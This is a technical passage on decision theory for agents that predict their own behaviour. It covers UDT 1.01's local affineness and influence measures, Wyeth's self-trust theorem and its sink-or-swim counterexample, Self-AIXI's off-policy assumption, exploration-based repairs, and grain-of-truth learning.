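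The self-belief condition limits this damage. In an additive game, π* takes the best action at every observation, so no belief about the other choices can raise the estimate for a above Vₒ(a). An agent that gives π* probability at least 1 − δ values π*(o) at V(π*) − δ or more. Its choice at o therefore loses at most δ, and its total loss is at most nδ. This holds even if its beliefs are correlated and several policies tie for best.

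Additivity is plausible when an agent faces many unrelated problems. In 20 counterfactual muggings with separate coins, each decision to pay affects only its own mugging, so the expected winnings add up. But utility isn't additive if the agent needs a fixed sum of money and a smaller amount is useless to it.

Coordination problems are not additive. In the numbered-copies game, if the first copy chooses A and the second chooses B, changing either choice alone loses the prize but changing both keeps it, so the effect of changing both is not the sum of the separate effects. Assuming additivity therefore excludes the game that led Dai to UDT 1.1.

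### Local affineness

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) applies a related condition to an agent that receives T observations one after another and can act before each. A history is the sequence of observations so far, and a policy gives the probability of each action at every history. Given a history h and a policy π, the environment e returns e(h, π), the probabilities of the next observation. These probabilities can depend on the whole policy, so the environment can contain predictors that react to what the agent would do at other histories.

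An environment is strongly locally affine if, for every history h, e(h, π) is an affine function of π. The probability of each next observation is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities at all histories. A given change to the policy at one history therefore has the same effect on that probability whatever the policy is at other histories.

A locally affine environment meets the same condition, except that its "probabilities" must add up to 1 but can individually be negative or greater than 1. Diffractor allows this so that the definition covers approximations to smooth environments. Such an approximation replaces the environment with its tangent at a chosen default policy, as a straight line can replace a curve near a point. The tangent is accurate for small changes to the default policy but may be badly wrong for large ones. To choose a useful default, the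 agent already needs some belief about what it does.

Affineness greatly reduces the information needed to describe an environment. Let |A| be the number of actions, |O| the number of observations at each step, and N = |O|ᵀ, which is roughly the number of histories. By Diffractor's estimate, a general environment takes about |A|ᴺ × N × |O| numbers to describe, because every policy can have its own effects. A locally affine environment takes about |A| × N² × |O|, because the description only has to specify how the action at each history affects what follows each of the others. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the first count has 312 digits and the second is about 4.2 million.

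An agent could track even less by estimating only how each action at each history affects its present expected utility. This requires about |A| × N numbers, or roughly 2,000 in this example. That total still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Diffractor suggests grouping similar histories together but has no principled way to do it.

### Influence measures

The weights in an affine environment measure how strongly each decision affects each event. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. For a history b, the probability that the next observation is 1 is a constant plus the sum, over all histories b′, of m(b′) times the probability of action 1 at b′. The weight m(b′) is positive if taking action 1 at b′ makes observation 1 after b more likely, and negative if taking it makes that observation less likely. The influence measure of b assigns each b′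 the absolute value of m(b′). If this value is 0.03, switching the action at b′ changes the probability of the next observation after b by three percentage points.

Influence also limits how much the action at b′ can change expected utility through its effect at b. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the limit is approximately the probability of reaching b times the influence of b′ on b. In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails raises the probability of receiving the $10,000 on heads from 0 to 1, so the influence is 1. Heads has probability ½, so this effect adds $5,000 to the expected payoff.

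In a strongly locally affine environment, the total influence on any one event is at most 1. If one policy plays action 1 wherever the weight is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and another does the opposite, their probabilities of observation 1 differ by exactly the total influence. This difference cannot exceed 1 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

It follows that rare mistakes do limited damage, although Diffractor does not draw this conclusion. If a policy's action probabilities change by at most η at every history, the probability of each next observation also changes by at most η. Over T steps, the prior value changes by at most Tη. With ten steps and a 1% chance of a mistake at each of about 1,000 histories, the loss is at most 0.1. But this small bound does not apply to a UDT 1.0 agent that misjudges which action is best, because it takes the wrong action every time.

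Diffractor uses influence measures mainly to ask whether an updateless agent will remain bound by foolish early commitments. The worst case is a world that rewards one exact policy and severely punishes any departure from it. If the agent's prior gives this world significant weight, no later observation can free the agent, because every action still seems to greatly affect what happened at the start. The tangent of such a world has a large influence at every history, so a limit on total influence would exclude the world.

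Roughly speaking, a decision depends mainly on its ordinary consequences when the probability of reaching that history exceeds the decision's influence on the start. Diffractor would like to prove that the average ratio of influence to probability tends to zero along every infinite sequence of observations. The fraction of decisions in which the agent defers to any fixed set of early commitments would then also tend to zero. This is a goal for future designs, and strong local affineness does not guarantee it for histories that the agent considered very unlikely.

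### Affine probabilities do not make utilities affine

Local affineness is a condition on the probability of the next observation, but UDT 1.0 requires the effects on expected utility to be additive. Expected utility depends on the probabilities of complete histories, which are products of the probabilities at each step. A product of affine functions is usually not affine.

Diffractor's Surprise Game shows the difference. The agent can take a safe reward of ½ or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. Each probability is affine in p, but the prior value is

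½(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = ½ + ½p − p².

This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 9⁄16. More complicated versions give longer polynomials, in which the best action at one observation depends on the policy at other observations. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues relate games with a single forgetful player, such as the absent-minded driver, to the problem of maximising a polynomial. The best policy and two kinds of equilibrium correspond to different kinds of optimal point of that polynomial.

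These kinds of optimum can also coincide without additivity. Team decision theory studies people who have different information but share a cost. By Radner's theorem, restated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), a stationary policy is best for the team if the cost is a convex and differentiable function of the team's actions and some further technical conditions hold. A policy is stationary if no member can lower the expected cost by a small change. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed one of the technical conditions.

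Choices can interact even when the loss is convex. Suppose two people each name a number, and the loss is the square of the difference between the numbers' sum and 10. Every stationary pair adds up to 10 and has zero loss, so all consistent beliefs are good. But if each person wrongly expects the other to name 3, both name 7 and the loss is 16. Radner's condition rules out bad fixed points, but it doesn't prevent losses when an agent's beliefs about itself are false.

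It also does not cover the numbered-copies game. If the cost were convex, the winnings would be concave, and no change from a stationary policy could increase them. The 50/50 policy in that game is stationary, but changing both probabilities can increase the winnings.

### The UDT 1.01 procedure

Since local affineness does not make UDT 1.0 optimal, Diffractor aims only for a good local optimum. A UDT 1.01 agent has beliefs about which histories are likely, what its own policy is, and how its actions affect events. At each history, it works out which action it would be best to play slightly more often than it expects to, then plays that action.

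In the Surprise Game, the slope of the prior value is ½ − 2p. The agent fights if it believes p is below ¼ and plays safe if it believes p is above ¼. Accurate beliefs should therefore stay near ¼, with the agent fighting about a quarter of the time. The agent resembles the liar program, whose output also has to look random for a forecast of it to be right.

Switching fully to the action that looks better can be worse than moving toward it gradually. Suppose an agent in the numbered-copies game expects to play A with probability 0.9 at number 1 and 0.89 at number 2. At both numbers, playing B more often looks better, so the agent plays BB and gets nothing. If it changed both probabilities in small steps and recalculated each time, the probability of playing A would fall faster at number 2, and the policy would eventually reach AB. If the two probabilities started exactly equal, the same process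 would lead the agent to play A half the time at each number.

Even small steps do not find the best policy in every game. In the coin game, they can lead the agent to take $10 on both sides. Diffractor hopes that bad local optima will be less of a problem in policy spaces with very many dimensions, since gradient methods work well for training neural networks. This is an argument by analogy and does not bound the loss.

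The full procedure also specifies whose beliefs to use for each kind of effect. The agent uses its current beliefs for effects on the future, and the beliefs of the earlier self that the decision affects for effects on its past. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest earlier self that did not yet know which branch would occur. In counterfactual mugging, that earlier self is the agent just before the coin toss, so the agent still counts the heads branch. A further term corrects for cases in which an earlier self expected the later one to misjudge the effects of commitments. The procedure adds all these effects, so an unexpectedly large benefit in the present can outweigh an earlier commitment.

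### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if it is listed in the policy's table. An agent's choice also depends on the results of its own calculations, such as an estimate of an action's value or of what it would do elsewhere. Diffractor calls these results unplanned observations because they are not in the table.

Adding such results to the table would make it much larger, and filling it in would require new calculations with unplanned results of their own. An agent's belief about its own policy is usually an unplanned result of this kind. UDT 1.1 also depends on a lot of information about how the environment reacts to each policy. Its definition puts this information into the prior without explaining how the agent obtained it.

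Diffractor's main optimality claim for UDT 1.01 uses this distinction. There are finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, and after every history the agent also receives unplanned information about utilities, influences and its own policy. The agent can respond to a history by choosing an algorithm, possibly at random, and running it on that information. Diffractor claims that, whatever mixture of algorithms the agent uses at a history, shifting the mixture slightly toward UDT 1.01 does at least as well as shifting it by the same amount toward any other algorithm. This compares only small changes, so the agent could still settle on $10 in the coin game.

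Diffractor calls the assumptions behind the claim worryingly strong. The sequence was to have ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but by December 2025 its page listed only five.

Another result concerns when to wait before deciding. It uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market where programs called traders bet on them. Suppose an agent's later estimates for two actions will be either 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.5, with equal probability. The agent can expect at most 0.5 if it decides now, but 0.65 if it waits and then takes the action with the higher estimate.

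Diffractor argues that a logical inductor will come to favour waiting if there are few enough actions and its current estimates equal what it expects its later estimates to be on average. The argument also assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to that action later. This assumption fails if another party can see a commitment made now but cannot predict what the agent will do later.

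To defer to an earlier self, the agent must be able to work out what that self would have believed about situations it never considered. *UDT1.01* arranges mathematical statements in batches, so that the price of a statement depends only on prices in its own batch and lower ones. Each batch contains finitely many statements and has finitely many batches below it and at least one above. Prices cannot depend on later days, and each day has a lowest batch. Diffractor proves from the conditions on the batches above and below that every batch has at least one immediate successor. A trader can therefore pass its unspent money up to a batch's immediate successors, which lets it bet on infinitely many statements within a finite budget.

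This arrangement undermines part of the case for UDT 1.01. Diffractor had argued that anyone whose estimates disagreed with the procedure's formula would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money. But constructing those bets requires looking at the prices of long statements before betting on short ones, which the batches forbid, and Diffractor has not resolved the conflict. Logical inductors also do not keep influence measures small, because traders can move a price a long way with very little money. Market prices could therefore assign an action a large influence in a great many situations, the pattern that binds an agent to foolish early commitments. Diffractor thinks an auction in which traders must put up real money for each claim of large influence might prevent this, but has not worked out how to build one.

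## Is it enough for an agent to trust that it will go on acting as it does?

An agent that acts over many steps has to estimate what it will do later, because the value of an action usually depends on the actions that follow it. An agent that believed it follows the best policy could use that policy as its forecast, but someone would first have to find the policy. Self-trust is a weaker condition, which an agent meets if it gives probability at least 1 − δ to continuing to act by the rule it in fact uses, whether or not that rule is optimal. According to Wyeth's broken theorem, self-trust is enough to make a certain agent nearly optimal. The theorem fails in a game with only two steps, because self-trust does not determine what the agent would do after an action it never takes.

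### From AIXI to an agent that predicts itself

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent in an unknown world, and no computer could run it. At each step, it sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. AIXI starts with a prior over a very large class of environments, each of which assigns probabilities to the next percept given the history and the current action. It updates this prior on the history, works out the best plan for the whole future, and takes the plan's first action.

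AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions, which it treats as inputs it will always be free to choose. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts actions and percepts together using ordinary Solomonoff induction, which mixes computable processes. AIXI's actions are not computable, so the true sequence lies outside the mixture, and the agent may never learn to predict it. According to Wyeth, some action sequences could cause this failure, but nobody knows whether AIXI would take them.

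Kusum describes a simpler failure of the same kind, which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane discovered. In a sequence of binary digits, every even-numbered digit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered digits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition. The odd-numbered digits correspond to the agent's actions and the even-numbered ones to its percepts.

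Reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, or rOSI, avoids the problem. It mixes all processes computable with a given reflective oracle. In Kusum's version, a process ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The predictor assigns every string at least this weight times the probability that ν assigns it. If ν has a 20-bit description, its probability for the data is therefore at most about a million times the predictor's, no matter how long the data is. Programs with access to the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so an agent that acts on these forecasts is one of the processes in the mixture and can learn to predict itself.

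Wyeth's agent uses rOSI, written ξ, to predict actions and percepts jointly. At history h, it gives each action a the value

Q(h, a) = E_ξ[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h, a],

and takes the action with the highest value. Here t is the current step, rₜ is the reward at that step, and γₜ is the weight the agent puts on it. The weights fall over time and add up to 1. The agent chooses only its present action. It predicts its later actions in the same way as it predicts the weather.

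Because the formula conditions on a, the agent also treats its action as evidence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define a very similar agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and argue that such an agent would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, since its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates.

The formula also conditions on the history, so this agent is not updateless and would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Wyeth therefore compares the agent with Bayes-optimal planning (choosing the best plan for the future given the history so far) rather than with UDT 1.1.

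As in the urn example, the two standards agree unless the agent's action after one observation affects cases which that observation has ruled out. This can happen when Omega predicts the agent. Even a correct version of Wyeth's theorem would therefore apply to UDT 1.1 only in worlds without such predictors.

### The claimed theorem

Let π_S be the agent's policy and ψ its environment, and let ψ^π_S be the true probabilities of histories when the agent acts in ψ. Wyeth writes the self-trust condition as

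ξ ≥ (1 − δ) ψ^π_S.

ξ must assign every finite history at least 1 − δ times its true probability. Equivalently, ξ is a mixture with weight 1 − δ on the true process and weight δ on some other distribution, which I will call the residual belief. The condition also requires the agent to know its environment almost perfectly, which isolates the question of what the agent needs to know about itself.

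Wyeth assumes that ψ is deterministic and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and claims that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that an agent meeting the condition comes within ε of the best plan's value. Wyeth summarizes the result as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." The condition does not require the agent's rule to be good.

The idea behind the proof is correct when the agent knows its rule exactly. Suppose that at every history, including those it never reaches, the agent takes the action that is best if it follows its rule afterwards. Then no plan can beat the rule. If a plan departs from the rule at a few steps, the rule's action at the last departure would have done at least as well, so removing that departure loses nothing. Removing the others one by one, from last to first, turns the plan into the rule without lowering its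 value. Departures in the distant future hardly matter, because the rewards there have little weight.

Wyeth expected the argument to survive a small doubt δ, and built the proof in three steps:

- The agent's estimate for an action is at most δ below the true value of taking that action and then following π_S.
- At each later step, π_S takes roughly the best action, so the proof can replace the value of following π_S with the value of the best plan. It does this for T steps, after which the remaining rewards have a total weight below ε. The estimate for each action is then at most ε + Tδ below the action's value under the best plan.
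- A similar bound holds for overestimates, so every action the agent takes is nearly optimal, and the small losses add up to a small total.

If each reward has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, T is about 45 for ε = 0.01. A doubt of one in 10,000 would then lead to an underestimate of at most 0.0145.

The last step can validly add the losses, although separate losses did not add up in the three-action game. Here, each loss compares the action taken with the best plan from the history the agent has actually reached, and the total shortfall is exactly the weighted sum of these losses.

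Wyeth marks an error in the middle step. The agent's estimates can be too low after actions it never takes, so the proof cannot assume that π_S takes the best actions there. The first step has a related problem. The weights 1 − δ and δ apply before the agent considers any action. If π_S never takes a, the true process assigns probability zero to a, so conditioning on a moves all the weight to the residual belief, however small δ is.

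Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, and a simple game shows that it is false. He thinks that cooperative oracles, which select better fixed points, might allow a repair.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits the example to Diffractor and uses it to criticise an assumption in another paper. An agent on an island would like to reach a second island but would rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying has a utility of 0.5, jumping in and swimming has a utility of 1, and jumping in and sinking has a utility of 0. This report adds these utilities and the calculations based on them.

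The table shows two priors the agent might have:

| Course of events | Prior of an agent that stays | Prior of an agent that jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Jump and swim | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| Jump and sink | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Under the first prior, the probability of sinking given a jump is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6, so jumping is worth 0.4 and the agent stays. It expected to stay with probability 0.98, so it meets the self-trust condition with δ = 0.02, yet it gets only half of what the best plan would get.

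Greater self-trust does not help. If the agent assigns only a one-in-a-million chance to not staying, and divides that chance in the same proportions as before, jumping is still worth 0.4. The agent stays for every positive δ, so no δ, however small, can guarantee a loss below 0.5. The environment is deterministic, as the theorem requires.

The agent's fear of sinking is mistaken. If it were in the water, it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and swim. But the agent's rule is to stay on the shore, so conditioning on a jump rules out the hypothesis that it follows this rule, and the estimate no longer depends on what the rule would do in the water. The $5 and $10 problem has the same cause, except that in the swimming example the agent misjudges its own later behaviour.

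The second prior meets the self-belief condition, because the best policy is to jump and then swim. An agent that gives this policy probability at least 1 − δ values jumping at 1 − δ or more and staying at 0.5, so it jumps and then swims whenever δ is below ½. The earlier proof for finite games gives the same limit on δ, since the best policy beats the next best by 0.5.

An agent with the second prior also meets the self-trust condition, since it behaves as it expects to. So self-trust is compatible with both outcomes, and an agent is guaranteed to jump only if it believes that it follows the best policy. The coin game also had good and bad fixed points, but there the agent had to match its choices across two branches, while the island has no coin, copy or predictor.

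Stronger self-trust would be enough. Suppose that after every history and every action, including actions the agent never takes, its beliefs put weight at least 1 − δ on what would really happen if it followed π_S from then on. Then every estimate is within δ of the action's true value, so the chosen action is at most 2δ worse than the best one. If the weights shrink by a factor γ at each step, the total shortfall is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, that is 0.02. This bound is elementary and unpublished, like those in earlier sections.

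However, a high prior probability for the agent's own rule is not enough for this stronger self-trust. The agent also has to believe that if it jumped by mistake, it would go back to following its rule in the water.

### The off-policy assumption in Self-AIXI

The same gap appears in an earlier proof about a similar agent, Self-AIXI. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted to explain the success of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search for good moves and train a network to predict the move the search will select, so that later searches start from better guesses. Self-AIXI takes this idea as far as possible. It learns to predict its own actions, and its only search is to compare the actions available now.

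Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on actions, while Wyeth's agent has a single joint mixture. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the separate mixtures start with no link between the agent's policy and its environment. But Wyeth shows that when both mixtures cover everything computable with a reflective oracle, their combined forecasts agree with rOSI's up to a constant factor. The choice between separate and joint mixtures then mostly affects what the agent assumes before it has much evidence.

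Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. The argument first shows that the agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate on the histories it actually experiences. On these histories, the best available action is then only slightly better than the predicted behaviour, by less than some small number β. The proof must get from this small one-step gain to a small shortfall, which is the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best plan. It uses the inequality

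shortfall now ≤ β + γ × (largest expected shortfall after any action).

The largest shortfall may follow an action the agent never takes, so its self-predictions after that action cannot improve through experience. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that this shortfall is, on average, at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, with 1 + α below 1/γ. The inequality then implies that the average shortfall is at most β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). If γ = 0.9, α must be below about 0.11. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.018.

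The published paper calls a policy that meets this assumption "sensible off-policy". It conjectures that Self-AIXI's policy meets it, except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth, who calls the assumption "reasonable off-policy", objects that it is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion".

The assumption fails on the island, even though the game has only two steps. Staying ends the game, so the shortfall after it is 0. After a jump, the predicted behaviour earns 0.4 when it could earn 1, so the shortfall is 0.6. The assumption would require 0.6 to be at most (1 + α) times 0, which is 0.

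Wyeth's objection is right in substance, because the assumption excludes the case that the proof most needs to cover, in which an agent predicts itself well in the situations it reaches and badly in those it avoids. Without that case, the rest of the argument is routine. The assumption does not strictly state the conclusion, since it only compares two shortfalls, and either could be large.

In experiments, an approximate version of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. These results suggest that the method can work in practice, but they do not test whether the off-policy assumption holds for the ideal agent.

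The proof also assumes that the agent's mixture includes its own policy, and Catt and colleagues left finding suitable classes of policies to future work. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This fills that gap but not the first one, since the agent that stays on the island also has consistent beliefs.

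### Why the agent plans only one step ahead

AIXI would have no difficulty on the island, because it would plan to jump and then swim. Planning two steps ahead is enough. Meulemans and colleagues define a k-step planner, which chooses its next k actions as if it controlled them and uses its self-predictions for everything later. But two steps are not enough for a longer crossing. If the agent must choose to keep swimming five times after it jumps, and it expects to sink at the last of these choices, it needs to plan six steps ahead.

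Meulemans and colleagues argue that short planning can compound. Once the agent has learned to predict its own k-step planning, planning k steps on top of those predictions amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on. They prove that k-step planners approach full planning under additional assumptions about the agent's beliefs. The island example shows why a one-step planner needs some assumption of this kind. An agent that never jumps gets no experience of how it behaves in the water, so it has no learned predictions of that behavior to plan on top of.

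Wyeth accepts this weakness because an agent may not control its future actions. In an example he takes from Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It would never learn that the plan fails, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Wyeth's agent can learn from experience that it misbehaves in those rooms, and it will then stay out if the damage is bad enough.

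Suppose the robot faces the same payoffs as the agent on the island, with 0.5 for staying out of the room, 1 for cleaning it and 0 for misbehaving there. If radiation causes misbehaviour 60% of the time, going in is worth 0.4, so the robot should stay out. The agent on the island makes the same calculation from the same probability but gets the wrong answer, because the probability is false there. An agent that assumes it controls its later actions chooses correctly on the island but wrongly enters the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

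Wyeth describes corruption in general with a function f that takes the action the agent selects and returns the action that occurs. Suppose the environment, the policy and f are all computable with the oracle, and every action always has at least some fixed positive probability of occurring. The agent's estimates then converge to the true values of its actions, with future corruption taken into account. In the limit, it selects a nearly optimal action.

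Wyeth's agent handles corruption of its present action less well. If something always swaps two actions, the agent selects the one it wants and gets the other. An earlier design, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, can cope because it recomputes at every step which actions it had meant to take. Wyeth considers his newer agent's behaviour reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants, assuming it has control.

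He also points out that the agent in the convergence result doesn't have to explore deliberately. Corruption occasionally makes it take actions it would never choose, so it learns what happens after them.

### A repair through exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof for Self-AIXI by adding deliberate exploration. Their version of the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks one of its |A| actions at random. Every action then has probability at least τ/|A|. Without the off-policy assumption, they show that the agent's shortfall eventually stays below some ε that depends on τ. The agent's mixtures must still include the true environment and its own policy, which a reflective oracle makes possible if the agent breaks ties at random.

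Exploration lets the agent check its predictions about plans it does not intend to follow. It carries out any given plan of L actions by chance with probability at least (τ/|A|)^L. If its predictions about that plan were badly wrong, its overall predictions would also be wrong by a smaller but fixed amount. The overall error tends to zero as the agent learns, so for any fixed L, the error about the plan must also tend to zero. Rewards after the first L steps have a total weight of γ^L, so a long enough plan covers nearly all of the total reward weight.

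Kim and Lee do not discuss Wyeth's theorem, but their method also leads to a corrected version of it. The following bound is a short unpublished consequence of their inequalities. Suppose that Wyeth's agent explores in the same way, that π is its policy including the exploration, and that ξ ≥ (1 − δ)ψ^π. The agent's probability for any event is then within δ of the true one. Applying Kim and Lee's steps at the start, instead of after a long period of learning, shows that the shortfall from the best plan is at most

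γ^L + 2τ/(1 − γ) + 4δ × [ |A|/τ + γ(|A|/τ)² + … + γ^(L−1)(|A|/τ)^L ].

For any ε, choosing L large enough, then τ small enough, then δ small enough makes this total less than ε. So self-trust is enough for near-optimality if the agent explores and its doubt is very small compared with its rate of exploration. The environment no longer has to be deterministic.

Over long periods, δ must be extremely small. With γ = 0.9, two actions, τ = 0.001 and L = 38, the first two terms are about 0.018 and 0.02, but δ must be less than 10⁻¹²⁶ to keep the last term below 0.01.

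In a short game, the requirement can be realistic. Suppose the agent on the island takes the unintended action 1% of the time at each choice, and assigns all its doubt δ to jumping and sinking. If it intends to stay, it still jumps 1% of the time, and then nearly always swims. With δ = 0.005, it values jumping at about 0.66, so it would rather jump, and staying is no longer a fixed point. With δ = 0.02, it values jumping at about 0.33 and stays. Its preference switches when δ is just under 0.01, close to its rate of accidental jumps.

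The agent must learn from its own exploration, not from another agent's behaviour. Kim and Lee show this for AIQI, another of their agents, which predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. In their example, an agent earns 1 if it chooses a particular action at every step of an episode, nothing if it starts with that action and later switches, and a small guaranteed reward if it starts with any other action. Suppose the guaranteed reward is 0.2, and AIQI learns by watching a policy that, after starting with the particular action, keeps choosing it to the end only 10% of the time. AIQI correctly learns that starting with that action has earned 0.1 on average, so it prefers the 0.2, even though it could earn 1 by choosing the action at every step itself.

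Exploration is also dangerous where mistakes are irreversible, and Kim and Lee's long-run guarantee does not count all of the damage. It compares the agent with the best plan from the history the agent has reached. Once the agent has drowned, even the best plan is worth nothing, so the agent's shortfall is zero. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly because, as they note, agents that meet stricter standards of long-run optimality die with certainty. The bound above includes the loss from drowning because it compares the agent with the best plan from the start. Exploration adds at most 2τ/(1 − γ) to that bound, so to keep the bound small, an agent that cares about the distant future must explore very rarely, and its doubt about itself must be smaller still.

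## Where could an agent's belief about its own policy come from?

The bounds in the last two sections assume that the agent already has a suitable belief about its own policy. A designer could write that belief into the agent's prior, or the agent could learn it by watching its own behaviour and by exploring, which means trying actions it would not otherwise take. Learning can make the agent's beliefs about its behaviour accurate, but that behaviour may still be bad. Exploration helps in some of these cases, but in a world with predictors it can also lead the agent away from the best policy.

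### Putting the agent's own policy in the prior

A Bayesian agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the process that produces the agent's data. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the term in 1993, in work on players who learn each other's strategies in repeated games.

Even a small grain of truth is enough for learning. If the prior gives weight w to the true process μ, the agent's probability for any sequence of events is at least w times the sequence's probability under μ. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so the agent's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew μ from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. For w = 1/100, this bound is about 6.6 bits over the agent's whole life.

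An agent that wants to learn its own policy needs a prior that includes that policy, but the policy depends on the prior, so adding the policy to the prior may change the policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same regress for two players. If player 1's strategy is missing from player 2's prior, we can add it, but this changes player 2's predictions and so may change player 2's strategy. The new strategy may be missing from player 1's prior, and adding it there may change player 1's strategy.

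The regress ends if the class of strategies contains every strategy that a player with beliefs about the class would choose. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates either forever or until a fixed round when it starts defecting, but once anyone has defected, it defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, so the best response is also in the class.

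Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a far larger class. Every program that can call the oracle defines a policy once the oracle has completed its probabilities, so a list of all programs also lists all these policies. The class contains a policy that works as a weighted mixture of all the policies in the class. The program for this mixture has access to its own code, so it can query the oracle for how likely it was to produce the actions so far, and it uses the answer to reweight the policies. The class also contains an agent that predicts its own future actions with this mixture and then takes the action with the highest estimated value, because the agent can make this choice with the oracle queries described earlier.

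The result is a version of Self-AIXI whose prior includes the policy it follows. One oracle has to complete the probabilities of both actions and percepts for the prior over environments to be equally broad. Wyeth and colleagues use an oracle that tracks which kind of symbol should come next.

Such a rich class seems to conflict with theorems by John Nachbar, who showed that in many repeated games no class of strategies can have all of the following properties:

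- players learn to predict each other;
- the class includes simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed;
- every player has a nearly best response in the class;
- for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in it only takes actions to which the random one gives at least a fixed positive probability.

The reflective-oracle class lacks the last property. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a policy that, at step t, asks the oracle about the t-th program and then does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic program appears somewhere in the list, and at the step matching its position, it takes an action that this policy never takes there. Randomness makes the class consistent, as it does with the liar program.

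A grain of truth is much weaker than self-trust or self-belief, which both require a probability of at least 1 − δ. If a policy's weight is 2 to the power of minus its description length, a policy with a 1,000-bit description starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A designer who wants self-trust from the start must raise that weight by hand. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, raising it changes the agent's policy, so the hypothesis to favour changes too. A program with access to its own code can deal with this by favouring the hypothesis "I act as this very program acts". Wyeth still finds adjusting prior weights clumsy, and would prefer to give the agent such knowledge as logical statements.

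Self-belief requires the favoured hypothesis to be the best policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a best policy if the environment responds only to the agent's actions and programs with the oracle can estimate the environment's probabilities. A designer could give that policy weight 1 − δ without working out its actions, because the oracle can report them. But an agent that can get the best policy's actions from the oracle has little need for UDT 1.0.

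### What an agent learns by watching itself

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging-of-opinions theorem, which underlies most results about Bayesian learning. Let ξ be the agent's predictions and μ the true process. The distance between them after a history h is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If ξ contains a grain of truth, then this distance tends to zero as h grows, with probability 1 under μ. The theorem does not require the world to be stable or to repeat itself. Meulemans and colleagues apply it to agents that predict both actions and percepts, so it also covers the agent's predictions of its own behaviour.

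Accurate predictions do not imply good behaviour. Suppose an agent plays the coin game once a day, updates on its past choices, and cares only about that day's winnings. Its prior gives probability 0.01 to always taking $20, 0.01 to always taking $10, and 0.98 to taking $20 with probability q, independently each time and on each side of the coin.

If q is 0.5, the agent expects $10.20 from taking $20 on the first day and $5.10 from taking $10, so it takes $20, which raises its estimate of the chance that it will do so again. After ten days it is about 91% sure that it always takes $20. If q is 0.3, it expects about $6.46 from taking $20 and $7.04 from taking $10, so it takes $10. After 20 days it is about 93% sure that it always takes $10. Both agents begin with a 1% grain of truth and come to predict themselves correctly, but because of a small difference in their priors, they learn different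 policies and the second earns half as much as the first.

The theorem also does not constrain beliefs about off-policy actions. On the island, an agent that always stays ashore may become certain that it will stay. The event "jump and then sink" then has a tiny probability under both ξ and μ, as the theorem requires. But the agent's decision depends on the probability of sinking given a jump, which is the ratio of two tiny numbers and can take any value.

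Exploration removes this freedom, as in Kim and Lee's repair. Suppose the agent actually jumps with a fixed probability τ, and ξ and μ differ by at most d on every event. Then the probabilities they assign conditional on a jump differ by at most 2d/τ, which shrinks to zero because d does as the agent learns.

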